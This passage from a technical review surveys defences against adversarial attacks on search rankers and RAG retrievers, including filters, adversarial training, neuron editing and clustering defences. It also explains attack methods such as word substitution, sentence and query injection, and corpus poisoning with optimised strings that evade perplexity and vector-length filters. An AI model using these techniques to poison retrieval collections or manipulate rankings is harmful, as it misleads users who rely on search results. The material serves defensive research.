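The filters still work against Brittle-BERT and PRADA. But EMPRA's passages had almost the same perplexity as the originals, and the acceptability filter flagged them only slightly more often. The acceptability filter flagged GPT-4's rewrites less often than the originals, perhaps because GPT-4 had corrected human mistakes. Changing the threshold cannot make a filter useful if it rates clean text as more suspicious than attacked text. Perplexity is more promising against the unnatural passages that gradient-based attacks plant for dense retrievers.

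CRAFT's passages were even closer to the originals. Its more successful version had an average perplexity of 42.5, against 45.1 for the unaltered passages, and Bigdeli and colleagues report an acceptability score of 0.8 for both. On a sample of 100 passages, the OSD spam filter flagged CRAFT's text about as often as the originals. It flagged EMPRA's text more often, which they attribute to EMPRA inserting words more heavily. They used thresholds between 0.40 and 0.70 to limit false positives. This makes the spam filter a weak test, because at a threshold of 0.66 it caught none of the attacked passages in Chen and colleagues' listwise task.

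*Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) tested a different detector on FSAP, which has a language model write whole misleading health documents. GPT-4o read each document and judged whether it was adversarial, without any training examples. Of the documents GPT-4o had written itself, 82.9% passed on the 2020 COVID-19 topics and 94.3% on the 2021 topics. Of those written by a 14.8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 97.9% and 96.5% passed.

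The DeepSeek figures overstate the danger. On the 2020 topics, only 31% of its documents took the false position they were supposed to take, compared with 68% of GPT-4o's. A document that doesn't make the false claim should pass a detector, so many of the passes may be correct. The pass rates also don't measure how many genuine health pages the same prompt would flag.

EMPRA and CRAFT were tested against general-purpose filters, and FSAP against a general-purpose language model. None was tested against a classifier trained on its own output. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such a classifier might do well, but a search engine's operator would first have to collect enough examples of the attack.

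### Finding advertisements in generated answers

Most of these filters look for awkward, ungrammatical or repetitive text, so they may miss a well-written advertisement. Research specifically on advertisements has mostly studied a different setting, in which a chatbot's operator blends them into the chatbot's answers. Heineking, Zelch and colleagues (2025), in *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025*, describe the aim of this research as letting users block such advertisements.

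The first dataset came from *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024). It contains answers from Microsoft Copilot and YouChat, along with about 6,000 versions into which GPT-4 inserted an advertisement. The wording of the advertisements varied widely. On a word-overlap score from 0 to 100, sentences advertising products in the same topic area averaged 7.6, and those from different areas averaged 2.5. A filter that uses a list of typical advertising phrases would therefore probably miss many of these advertisements.

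In 2025, Touché, a workshop that organises shared evaluations, ran a competition in which teams wrote answers containing advertisements meant to be hard to spot, and also built detectors. According to the summary in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, fine-tuned transformers detected the advertisements better than simpler methods such as logistic regression on word counts.

*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* used nine new test sets to test detectors on changes in advertising style and in the model that wrote the text. The advertisements could be overt or covert and could appeal to reason or emotion. Detectors that marked the exact words of the advertisement were very effective and largely kept their accuracy when the style changed. Small models that could run on a user's device, such as random forests, were brittle. A search engine is less constrained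 than a user's device because it can run a larger model once per page at indexing time.

These results are more encouraging than Chen and colleagues' results on unseen attacks, but they may not carry over to web pages. The detectors were trained on chatbot answers to mostly commercial queries, and 31% of the 44,727 answers in the dataset contained an advertisement. Web pages vary much more in style, and a far smaller share of them probably contain planted advertisements, so a larger share of the flagged pages would be false positives.

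Touché extended the task in 2026 with *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, in which teams classify an answer, mark the advertisement, and then rewrite the answer without it. Human annotators and a language model grade the rewritten answers for fluency, relevance and correctness. Touché's September workshop programme lists a detector that takes the query into account. That may help to spot a product nobody asked about, but the query-aware detectors in Chen and colleagues' test were the ones that discarded relevant passages.

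Marking the advertisement gives a system an alternative to deleting the page. A chatbot that retrieves web pages could cut the marked sentence before its language model reads the passage, so a false positive would remove only that sentence, not the whole source. An ordinary search engine could cut the sentence from the preview in its results, but users would still see the advertisement when they opened the page.

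## Experiments that retrain the ranker or edit its neurons

Filters and confidence discounts use a second model to correct the ranker's output. Researchers have also tried changing the ranker itself so that an attacker's edits affect its scores less. This needs no detector and removes no pages, but the altered model also handles every ordinary query, so the change can have side effects on any ranking. Tamber and Lin cite this difficulty in explaining why they tested only classifiers and stricter prompts, since a hardened ranker has to resist attacks and still rank well, while a classifier only has to recognise them.

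### Adversarial training

The standard way to harden a ranker is adversarial training, which adds attacked documents to the training data. In *Stop Hardening Everything*, Liu and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over p in V of L(f(q, d ⊕ p; θ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the ranker's parameters, d ⊕ p for document d with the edit p, V for the set of permitted edits, y for the correct answer and L for the training loss, which measures how wrong the ranker is. The inner maximum is the loss under the attacker's most harmful edit, and the trainer chooses parameters to minimise it. In practice, the trainer repeatedly attacks some documents and adjusts the ranker to score them correctly.

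No one can solve the inner problem exactly. If an attacker may replace up to 20 words and each word has four synonyms, a 58-word passage has more than 10²⁷ permitted versions. Training therefore uses the damaging edits that a search can find, so the ranker learns to resist those and may remain vulnerable to others.

Adversarial training can also make ordinary rankings worse. The ranker may overfit to the patterns of one attack, and attacked examples may replace clean ones if the training budget is fixed. Some edits also change the meaning of a passage. If an attack replaces "fever" with "heat" in a medical passage, a ranker that learns to give both versions the same score becomes a little worse at telling the two words apart.

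### Perturbation-invariant training

Liu and colleagues designed perturbation-invariant adversarial training (PIAT) to reduce this cost. They begin by splitting the ranker's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of documents that the ranker misplaces without any attack. The boundary error is the share it ranks correctly but that a permitted edit could move past the correct position. The robust error is the sum of the two. If a ranker misplaces 30 of 100 documents and an attacker could lift 25 of the other 70, the robust error is 55%. Ordinary training aims to reduce only the natural error, so a very accurate ranker can still be easy to attack.

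The boundary error is hard to reduce directly because most documents have no known correct rank. Liu and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper bound:

boundary error ≤ share of documents whose rank some permitted edit can change

The bound holds because any edit that lifts a document also changes its rank. Its advantage is that the trainer needs no labels and only has to compare the ranker's order before and after an attack.

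Liu and colleagues also argue that the bound is tight, with a gap no larger than the natural error. Their proof wrongly treats every change of rank as crossing the boundary, although under their definition a correctly ranked document crosses it only by rising. If a ranker placed every document correctly and edits could only push documents down, the boundary error would be zero but the bound could be 100%. The method doesn't need a tight bound to work, but a penalty built on the bound discourages falls in rank as well as rises. That is reasonable when an edit substitutes synonyms, but it would be counterproductive when an edit adds an advertisement, because the page should then fall.

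The training loss has one term for each kind of error:

loss = λ × clean loss + (1 − λ) × adversarial loss

The clean loss is an ordinary ranking loss on labelled passages. For the adversarial loss, Liu and colleagues took 100,000 training queries, sampled ten unlabelled candidates for each, and replaced up to 20 words in each candidate with synonyms. The adversarial loss penalises differences between the ranker's outputs on the clean and attacked lists.

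They tried three ways to measure the difference. The first, KL divergence, compares the two sets of scores after turning each into probabilities. They considered it too lenient when one document jumps from the bottom to the top and the others each move down only one place. The other two, ListNet and ListMLE, compare whole orderings. ListMLE takes the order before the attack as the target:

adversarial loss = −Σⱼ log [ exp(s′ⱼ) / (exp(s′ⱼ) + exp(s′ⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(s′ₙ)) ]

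where s′ⱼ is the score after the attack of the document that ranked in position j before it. Suppose three documents score 3, 2 and 1, and an attack raises the last one to 3.5. The loss increases from 0.72 to 2.81, and training reduces it mainly by pushing the attacked document's score back down.

The results for a BERT ranker on 1,000 MS MARCO queries were:

| Training | Clean MRR@10 | Attacked MRR@10 | Attack success rate |
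|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| Random synonyms added to the data | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| PIAT with KL divergence | 0.386 | 0.369 | 41.2% |
| PIAT with ListNet | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1% |
| PIAT with ListMLE | 0.391 | 0.371 | 38.3% |

Plain adversarial training recovered over a third of the MRR lost to the attack, but lowered clean MRR by 0.009. PIAT recovered more and also raised clean MRR. The same pattern held for an older neural ranker and for PROP, a language model designed for search. Liu and colleagues credit the clean gain to the extra information in the unlabelled documents. The gain is small, and for BERT only the ListMLE version significantly beat the best alternative on clean MRR@10.

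The weight λ sets the balance between the two goals. Liu and colleagues used 0.5 for their main results and varied it from 0.2 to 0.8. Raising it to 0.8 let attacks do considerably more damage and hardly improved clean MRR. Lowering it to 0.2 reduced clean MRR noticeably and made the model only a little more robust.

All these tests used the same kind of word substitution as PIAT's training. Liu and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with the time needed to create the attacked examples.

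Results for dense retrievers were less favourable. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, compared training methods on BERT models of many sizes. Adversarial training gave the best robustness but poor effectiveness on clean data. These results probably differ from PIAT's partly because they kept the total amount of training data constant, so attacked examples replaced between a quarter and a half of the original data.

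They also proposed adjusting the weight during training instead of fixing it in advance. With ω as the weight on robustness, each step applies

new ω = ω − 0.1 × (clean loss / robustness loss − 1/ω₀)

and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The starting weight ω₀ comes from the best balance found in earlier runs. If the clean loss is too large relative to the robustness loss, ω falls and the next step gives more weight to clean ranking. This came close to the best trade-off they had observed. They measured robustness as an average over attacks and unfamiliar collections, so their results don't isolate how much the adjustment helps against attacks.

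### Training against several kinds of attack

Each attack in the PIAT experiments replaced words in a passage. Tamber and colleagues asked whether training against one kind of attack also helps against others. They trained a dense retriever built on BERT and a reranker built on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as well as reward models, which score chatbots' answers. They tested the two search models against five attacks:

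- crude edits, which insert, delete or swap characters and duplicate, delete or swap words
- HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to choose tokens to replace
- contextual substitution, in which a language model suggests words that fit the surrounding text
- sentence injection into a relevant passage
- query injection into an irrelevant passage.

The first three attacks search for many edits in succession. Tamber and colleagues tested the two kinds of injection with text pasted in unchanged and with text that a language model had blended into the passage.

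They used a penalty to train against crude edits, HotFlip and sentence injection. For each passage d in a training batch, they made an attacked copy d′ with a single edit or insertion and added this to the loss:

w × max(0, score(q, d′) − score(q, d))²

The penalty is zero unless the attacked copy scores higher than the original. For query injection, they compared an irrelevant passage containing the query, n′, with a relevant passage r:

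w × max(0, score(q, n′) − score(q, r))²

If the relevant passage scores 0.80 and the injected one scores 0.85, the penalty is 2.56 at w = 1,024, the dense retriever's medium setting. Doubling the gap to 0.10 quadruples the penalty. If the injected passage scores 0.79, there is no penalty, even though it might still rank second.

Two further methods do not depend on a particular text attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) training slightly changes the vectors that represent the input tokens to make the ranker's output worse, and trains the ranker to answer correctly anyway. Paraphrase training rewards the model for giving a passage and its paraphrase similar scores.

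The table gives the reranker's results at medium training strength. For the three attacks that search for edits, the number in brackets is the average number of edits needed:

| Training | Crude edits | HotFlip | Contextual words | Sentence injection | Query injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Crude edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% | 3.05% |
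| HotFlip | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| PGD | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Injection | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% (114) | 98.3% (55) | 94.5% (88) | 21.1% | 2.57% |
| Combined | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training the reranker against one kind of word or character edit also helped against the others. After it trained on crude edits, HotFlip needed an average of 106 edits to succeed, up from 62, even though the training included no gradient-guided edits like HotFlip's. Training with only one edit per passage also slowed attacks that make hundreds of edits.

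But this training did not protect against injection. The reranker trained on crude edits was slightly easier to fool with an inserted sentence than the standard one, and a weaker version of the same training raised the injection success rate from 21% to 29%. Training on injections nearly eliminated successful injections but left the reranker slightly more vulnerable to word and character edits. An operator who trains a reranker only against the word substitutions common in research could therefore leave it vulnerable to inserted sentences.

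Tamber and colleagues also calculated how consistently robustness changed with training strength. Some of the correlations make the improvement look larger than it was. For the dense retriever, the correlation between PGD training strength and the success rate of sentence injection was −0.58, but the success rate fell only from 31.2% to 27.0%, even at the strongest setting.

They combined training on crude edits, HotFlip, PGD and injection because each covered weaknesses that the others missed. To save time, they gave each passage one randomly chosen text attack and applied PGD throughout. They left out paraphrases, which had helped little. The combined reranker was less robust to HotFlip than one trained on HotFlip alone, but it was the only one that did well against both edits and injection.

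Injection training helped the dense retriever less than the reranker. With combined training, the share of inserted sentences that raised a passage's score fell from 31.2% to 10.4% in the dense retriever, compared with a fall to 0.32% in the reranker. The most intensive injection training lowered the dense retriever's share to 4.5%. Much of the difference may be because a dense retriever encodes the passage without the query, so it has less information for identifying a sentence that doesn't belong.

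These figures don't measure how well the training works against promotional insertions. Both the penalty and the test concern only whether an inserted sentence raises the passage's score, whereas an advertiser needs only to keep the score the same. A stricter penalty could require the edited passage to score lower than the original by some margin, but Tamber and colleagues did not test one.

Success rates for edits remain high partly because the test attacker had a large search budget. In a separate comparison, Tamber and colleagues trained the dense retriever heavily against crude edits. This training cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 9% when the attacker was limited to 128 rounds of edits with 64 candidates each, but only from 99.7% to 78% when the attacker had the full budget. Few real attackers could query a search engine that often, and the edited text was mostly gibberish. But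 an attacker with a good copy of the ranker could test edits privately.

### Clean rankings after the training

Combined training also slightly improved clean rankings. Average nDCG@10 over twelve collections rose from 0.570 to 0.577 for the dense retriever and from 0.615 to 0.624 for the reranker. The averages conceal larger changes on individual collections:

| Model and training | Average | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | Climate-FEVER | Natural Questions |
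|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, standard | 0.570 | 0.741 | 0.718 | 0.313 | 0.516 |
| Retriever, strong PGD | 0.573 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.358 | 0.425 |
| Retriever, combined | 0.577 | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.354 | 0.527 |
| Reranker, standard | 0.615 | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.314 | 0.570 |
| Reranker, weak injection | 0.614 | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.344 | 0.567 |
| Reranker, medium injection | 0.619 | 0.776 | 0.764 | 0.352 | 0.566 |
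| Reranker, strong injection | 0.614 | 0.759 | 0.730 | 0.344 | 0.565 |
| Reranker, combined | 0.624 | 0.781 | 0.778 | 0.343 | 0.583 |

With combined training, the retriever improved on eight collections and got worse on four, including the finance forum FiQA. Climate-FEVER alone accounts for nearly half of the retriever's gain. The reranker improved on ten collections and got worse on two.

Strong PGD training raised the retriever's average score but cut nDCG@10 by 0.091 on Natural Questions, a set of search queries answered from Wikipedia. The average can therefore be misleading, because a search engine that mainly handles such questions would have become much worse.

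Injection training lowered the reranker's score on both TREC sets at every strength, by up to 0.042 on the 2020 queries. These sets are the closest to ordinary web search. A ranker trained to penalise off-topic sentences may also demote useful passages whose answer is surrounded by other material. But the drop was smallest at medium strength, and Tamber and colleagues report only one result for each setting, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

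Two features of the experiment also favour the clean results. Tamber and colleagues chose the medium strength of each method because it gave the lowest loss on clean validation data, and much of the gain probably comes from PGD, which on its own raised the retriever's average to 0.581. The combined version scores 0.004 lower than the PGD-only retriever but resists injection much better, which still seems a worthwhile trade-off.

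The combined training took about 20 hours on one H100 GPU for the retriever and about 40 hours on four H100s for the reranker. After retraining a dense retriever, an operator also has to recompute every passage vector in the collection. The models were small, and Tamber and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

### Finding and editing vulnerable neurons

Retraining changes every parameter in the model. *Stop Hardening Everything* starts from the hypothesis that a small number of neurons cause most of the vulnerability. Liu and colleagues' method, Search in the Model, uses a few hundred attacked documents to find these neurons and changes only them.

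A transformer consists of layers, each with a feed-forward network that processes the representation of each token. A neuron here is one value in the middle of that network:

m = σ(hW + b)

where h is the incoming representation, W and b are learned weights, σ is a simple non-linear function, and each element of m is the activation of one neuron.

The method begins with a probe set of 500 pairs of a query and a document, each with an attacked version of the document. Liu and colleagues run the ranker on the original and attacked versions and record how much each neuron's activation changes. They then calculate a vulnerability score for neuron i:

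Vᵢ = average over the probe set of |mᵢ(q, d) − mᵢ(q, d′)| × ωᵢ

The factor ωᵢ is the size of the gradient of the ranking loss with respect to that neuron. A neuron scores high only if the attack changes its activation and that change affects the ranking.

Taking the 128 highest-scoring neurons would be wasteful, because many of them react to the same attacked documents in the same way. Liu and colleagues instead choose neurons one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

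0.7 × Vᵢ − 0.3 × (highest similarity to any neuron already chosen)

Two neurons are similar if the same attacks disturb them. Suppose the method chooses neuron A first. Neuron B has a vulnerability of 0.8 and a similarity to A of 0.95, which gives it a value of 0.275. Neuron C has a vulnerability of 0.6 and a similarity to A of 0.2, which gives it a value of 0.36, so the method picks C next. The result depends on the scale of the vulnerability scores, since similarity cannot exceed 1, and Liu and colleagues don't state whether they rescale the scores.

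They then adjust the chosen neurons' weights so that each neuron responds to the attacked document as it does to the original. The error to reduce is the sum of squared differences between the two responses. The update is

new weights = old weights − η × sign(gradient of the error)

with η = 0.000005. Because the formula uses only the sign of the gradient, every weight moves by the same tiny amount, up or down.

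Liu and colleagues call the method "training-free". It avoids retraining the whole model on a large dataset, but it still needs attack examples, gradients to score the neurons and gradient steps to correct them. The number of steps is unclear, and anyone reimplementing the method would need to know it. If a neuron has 768 inputs of around 1 in size, a single step changes their weighted sum by at most about 0.004. That seems too small to produce the reported improvement, so they presumably repeated the step many times.

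Liu and colleagues report that the edited neurons make up less than 0.01% of the model's parameters. In a model the size of BERT-base, each neuron has 768 incoming weights and one bias, so 128 neurons would account for about 0.09%, which is higher but still a very small share.

An ablation that changed one part of the method at a time supports both the selection rule and the correction. It used monoBERT, a BERT-based cross-encoder, and a probe set made with a language-model attack. The full method had a clean MRR@10 of 0.382 and an attack success rate of 41.8%. Choosing neurons by vulnerability alone gave 0.380 and 43.6%. Switching the chosen neurons off instead of correcting them gave 0.372 and 46.9%, which suggests that the vulnerable neurons also help rank results for ordinary queries.

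### How the edited ranker performed

The tests used two attacks, the gradient-based RL-MARA and FSAP, which uses a language model. Liu and colleagues built each defence with one attack and tested it on both. They compared their method with plain adversarial training, PIAT, the certified defence CertDR and SNS, an earlier method that finds sensitive neurons and regularises them. For monoBERT on MS MARCO, with RL-MARA as the seen attack, the results were:

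| Defence | Clean MRR@10 | MRR@10, seen attack | Success, seen attack | MRR@10, unseen attack | Success, unseen attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.383 | 0.302 | 95.3% | 0.285 | 98.5% |
| CertDR | 0.321 | 0.284 | 59.2% | 0.271 | 68.8% |
| Adversarial training | 0.375 | 0.323 | 58.2% | 0.310 | 67.5% |
| PIAT | 0.386 | 0.354 | 48.3% | 0.338 | 59.1% |
| SNS | 0.372 | 0.359 | 43.2% | 0.342 | 54.7% |
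| Search in the Model | 0.388 | 0.365 | 39.2% | 0.351 | 47.6% |

Search in the Model had the best result in every column. An attack counts as successful if it raises a document's rank at all, so a success rate below 50% means that the edits no longer reliably raise a document's rank. MRR under the unseen attack was still 0.037 below its clean value, so some edited documents still overtook the relevant passage.

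The clean results were less consistent in the other tests. In the eight combinations of ranker, test collection and seen attack that Liu and colleagues report, clean MRR was higher than the undefended ranker's in three and lower in five, including all four in which FSAP was the seen attack. Most of the changes were tiny. The largest loss was for monoT5 on the TREC 2019 queries, from 0.851 to 0.827, while PIAT scored 0.832. That test had only 43 queries, so the loss could be chance, but monoT5 also lost 0.010 with the same seen attack on MS MARCO, where the test used 1,000 queries.

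Every defence in the table also lowered the unseen attack's success rate by at least about 30 percentage points. This looks more encouraging than Tamber and colleagues' results, but the two studies define success differently. Both attacks here also try to lift a low-ranked passage, whereas Tamber and colleagues' sentence injections start from a passage that is already relevant.

It is also unclear how Liu and colleagues adapted FSAP. They describe it as a source of sentence-level changes, but in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, FSAP generates whole documents, which have no original to outrank.

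The results for the undefended rankers are also hard to explain. A ranker with no defence has seen neither attack, so its MRR under FSAP should be about the same whichever attack the defences were built on. For monoBERT on the TREC queries, it was 0.592 when FSAP was the unseen attack and 0.629 when it was the seen one. Under RL-MARA, the two values were 0.583 and 0.638. Sampling different documents could cause some variation, but in every such pair MRR was lower when the attack was labelled unseen, so the attacked documents may have differed systematically. Comparing defences within a column is therefore safer than comparing the seen and unseen columns.

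Search in the Model took 0.4 hours with 500 probe pairs, much less time than PIAT, which took 15 hours with a million attacked examples, or CertDR, which took 2 hours with 20,000. Liu and colleagues don't name the hardware or say whether these times include generating the attacks.

They acknowledge three limitations. The probe set may bias the choice of neurons towards the attack used to make it. Vulnerable neurons may be distributed differently in other kinds of model, such as lightweight rankers. The method also treats vulnerability as fixed, although an adaptive attacker might find new weak points after the first are repaired. The operator would then have to scan and edit the ranker again, which would take 0.4 hours each time and be far more practical than repeating PIAT's training.

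## Experiments with poisoned collections and dense retrievers

Because a dense retriever computes each passage's vector before any query arrives, the same vector serves every search, and one well-placed passage can turn up in many of them. If n queries have the vectors q₁ to qₙ, the average dot-product score of a passage with vector p is

(1/n) Σ qᵢ · p = q̄ · p

where q̄ is the average of the query vectors. The attacker needs only one text whose vector lines up with that average. In corpus poisoning, the attacker adds such passages to the collection and leaves existing pages alone. Many RAG systems hand the retriever's top five or ten passages straight to a language model, with no reranker in between to catch them.

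### How few planted passages are enough

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, wrote passages using one set of queries and tested them on another. They had full access to each retriever's parameters. The collection was the 2.7 million Wikipedia passages of Natural Questions (NQ). The table gives the percentage of unseen queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20:

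| Retriever | 1 planted | 10 planted | 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR, trained on NQ | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, each of these retrievers failed on at least half the queries. BM25 returned none of 50 planted passages, even when Zhong and colleagues optimised them for BM25. Most of the planted text was gibberish, but ten passages that each began with a fixed false claim still reached Contriever's top 20 for 59.6% of queries.

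Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, built a stronger attack and aimed it at queries about one subject, such as Harry Potter. Each planted passage contained a fixed message followed by an optimised string of words. In six of nine retrievers, ten of these passages among MS MARCO's 8.8 million were enough to reach the top ten results for more than half of the unseen queries on the subject, on average. The attack was much less effective on general queries, reaching the top ten for between 5% and 20% of them in most models, even with 100 passages.

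In one of their case studies, which is close to ordinary advertising, they invented a phone brand and added ten copies of a plain advertisement for it to a collection full of text about real phones. The advertisement never reached the top ten. When they attached an optimised string to each copy, the brand appeared in the top ten for 76% of unseen queries about buying a phone, about as often as the iPhone did. A fluent advertisement on a page of its own therefore poses little threat to a dense retriever unless someone adds text to get it retrieved.

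Both attacks need access to the retriever's parameters, and Zhong and colleagues found that passages written for one model almost never worked against another. This protects a search engine with a private model, but many systems use public ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif found the newer Qwen3-Embedding about as vulnerable as the average older model. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports that attack success varies substantially with the retriever, the collection and the number of planted passages.

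Planted passages also push relevant ones out of the top results. In *RAGuard* (2026), poisoning at a rate of 10% lowered a dense retriever's Recall@5, the share of relevant passages found in the first five results, from 0.282 to 0.259 on NQ. An adversarially trained retriever scored 0.319 on the poisoned collection.

### Perplexity filters

The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) sorts defences for RAG by the stage at which they act. The defences considered here act before a language model reads the passages, so an ordinary search engine could use them too.

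The simplest defence is a perplexity filter, which removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. It worked well on early attacks. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2 separated their planted passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly, but they did not measure retrieval again after filtering the collection.

Later attacks planted documents with perplexity similar to that of clean text. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) reports an average perplexity of 143 for clean NQ documents, 989 for documents with gradient-optimised words for Contriever, 119 for documents with the query pasted in, and 74 for documents that a language model had rewritten to match the query. An upper limit on perplexity cannot catch the last two kinds without also removing a large part of the clean collection. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also reports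 that the perplexities of clean and planted text overlapped considerably.

The text planted in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) is hard to detect even though it makes no sense to a reader, because its perplexity is close to that of natural text.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested an attacker who knew about the perplexity filter. They set the limit at the highest perplexity of any clean passage, so the filter removed no clean text. The filter stopped their original attack on the retriever E5. But when they shortened the optimised string or also optimised it for fluency, the attack kept most of its success after filtering.

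### Limits on vector length

A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as the angle θ between them:

q · p = |q| |p| cos θ

A single passage's vector cannot point in the same direction as the vectors of many different queries, but it can be very long. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths of the passage and query vectors, leaving only the cosine of the angle between them.

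Suppose two unrelated queries have the vectors q₁ = (1, 0) and q₂ = (0, 1). Passage A = (1.2, 0.5) answers the first and passage B = (0.5, 1.2) answers the second. An attacker plants P = (3, 3), which points halfway between the queries. The search engine then limits all passage vectors to a maximum length of 1.5, which shortens P to (1.06, 1.06) and does not change A or B.

| Passage | Length | Dot product with q₁ | Dot product with q₂ | Cosine with q₁ | Cosine with q₂ |
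|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| B | 1.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| P | 4.24 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| P, shortened | 1.50 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Under the dot product, P ranks first in both searches without the limit and second in both with it. Under cosine similarity, it ranks second in both, with or without the limit.

To apply a limit α, the engine multiplies each passage vector by min(|p|, α) / |p|. The formula that Zhong and colleagues print has this fraction upside down and would make long vectors longer, but their results fit the correct version. For Contriever on NQ with 50 planted passages, they were:

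| Limit on length | Attack success, top 20 | Clean accuracy, top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| Near 0 (same order as cosine) | 0.0% | 49.8% |

A limit of 1.75 nearly eliminated the attack and lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points. Even the loosest limit lowered it by more than that, so there may be no setting that preserves this retriever's clean accuracy. Contriever's training used the dot product, so the lengths of its clean vectors probably carry some useful information.

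Ben-Tov and Sharif instead removed every passage whose vector was longer than the longest clean one. This filter also caught their original adversarial passages, so they wrote new ones with a penalty on vector length. The penalty weakened the attack considerably, but the new passages still reached the top ten for 9.6% of unseen queries on the target subject despite the filter, compared with almost none for older attacks.

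Limiting vector length does not protect a retriever that already uses cosine similarity, such as the E5 model in the phone experiment. Queries on one subject can lie close together. If q₁ and q₂ were 20 degrees apart, a planted vector halfway between them would have a cosine of 0.985 with both and could beat good passages without any extra length. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that dot-product retrievers were more vulnerable overall. Among cosine retrievers, those that give even random pairs of texts a high similarity tended to be easier targets.

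### Comparing a passage with its neighbours

Other defences compare the retrieved passages with one another. Some look for passages that are too similar, because an attacker who plants several for the same query often produces near-copies. Others look for a passage that has little in common with the rest.

TrustRAG, built by Zhou and colleagues, looks for near-copies among the retrieved passages. It divides the passages into two clusters by their vectors and removes a cluster if its members are very close together. Before removing anything, it checks how much wording the members share, to avoid discarding clean passages in the same cluster as a planted one.

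For each query, Zhou and colleagues planted one to five passages and retrieved five. They scored detection by F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the F1 score, then the percentage of clean passages kept. HotpotQA is a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

| Passages planted | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
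| 0 | – / 87.6 | – / 66.8 | – / 81.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 / 86.3 | 5.0 / 66.0 | 9.7 / 80.5 |
| 2 | 89.5 / 91.0 | 73.4 / 69.3 | 90.2 / 82.3 |
| 4 | 90.8 / 92.0 | 87.2 / 88.0 | 91.9 / 90.0 |

The filter worked well against two or more planted passages but almost never caught one planted alone. Zhou and colleagues accept this because a language model later checks the remaining passages. A search engine without that step would have almost no protection against a lone planted passage.

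The first row shows results without an attack, where the filter discarded 12% of clean passages on NQ and 33% on MS MARCO. Clean passages that agree with each other can look like an attacker's copies. Users would lose little if most of the discarded passages were near-duplicates, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how many were relevant.

*SeCon-RAG* (2025) applies the same idea to the whole collection before retrieval and removes documents that lie too close to the centre of a cluster. On the web, this could also remove legitimate pages that share a template, such as product listings or weather reports.

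GRADA, from Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, looks for the odd one out. It retrieves ten passages, links each pair according to their similarity, and passes scores along the links in the way that Google's PageRank does for web pages. Passages with strong links to the others rise, and the system keeps the top five. The best version also subtracts a penalty for resembling the query:

link = max(0, sim(a, b) − 0.4 × [sim(a, q) + sim(b, q)])

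Zheng and colleagues report that clean passages have an average similarity of 0.82 to one another, while planted passages have an average similarity of only 0.35 to clean ones. The link between two passages is their similarity minus a penalty that rises with their similarity to the query. At these averages, two clean passages that each have a similarity of 0.6 to the query have a link of 0.34. A planted passage with a similarity of 0.95 to the query has no link to either, because 0.35 − 0.62 is below zero. But a clean passage equally similar to the query would have links of only 0.20 to them, so the penalty also weakens the links of the most relevant clean passages.

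They planted one passage per question, made by placing the question in front of a fluent false answer. The percentage of planted passages left in the top five was:

| Defence | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Ordinary reranker (BGE) | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| GRADA, vector similarity | 55 | 69 | 84 |
| GRADA, BM25 similarity | 25 | 34 | 64 |
| GRADA, BM25 similarity and query penalty | 13 | 19 | 19 |

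The ordinary reranker gave no protection, because a passage that opens with the question also looks relevant to the reranker. GRADA removed most of the planted passages even though they were fluent, but it depends on clean passages being in the majority. When half the retrieved passages were planted, it removed only 38% of the planted ones. Zheng and colleagues measured GRADA's effect on clean queries only through a language model's answers, so its effect on retrieval quality for those queries is unknown.

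### Splitting and masking passages

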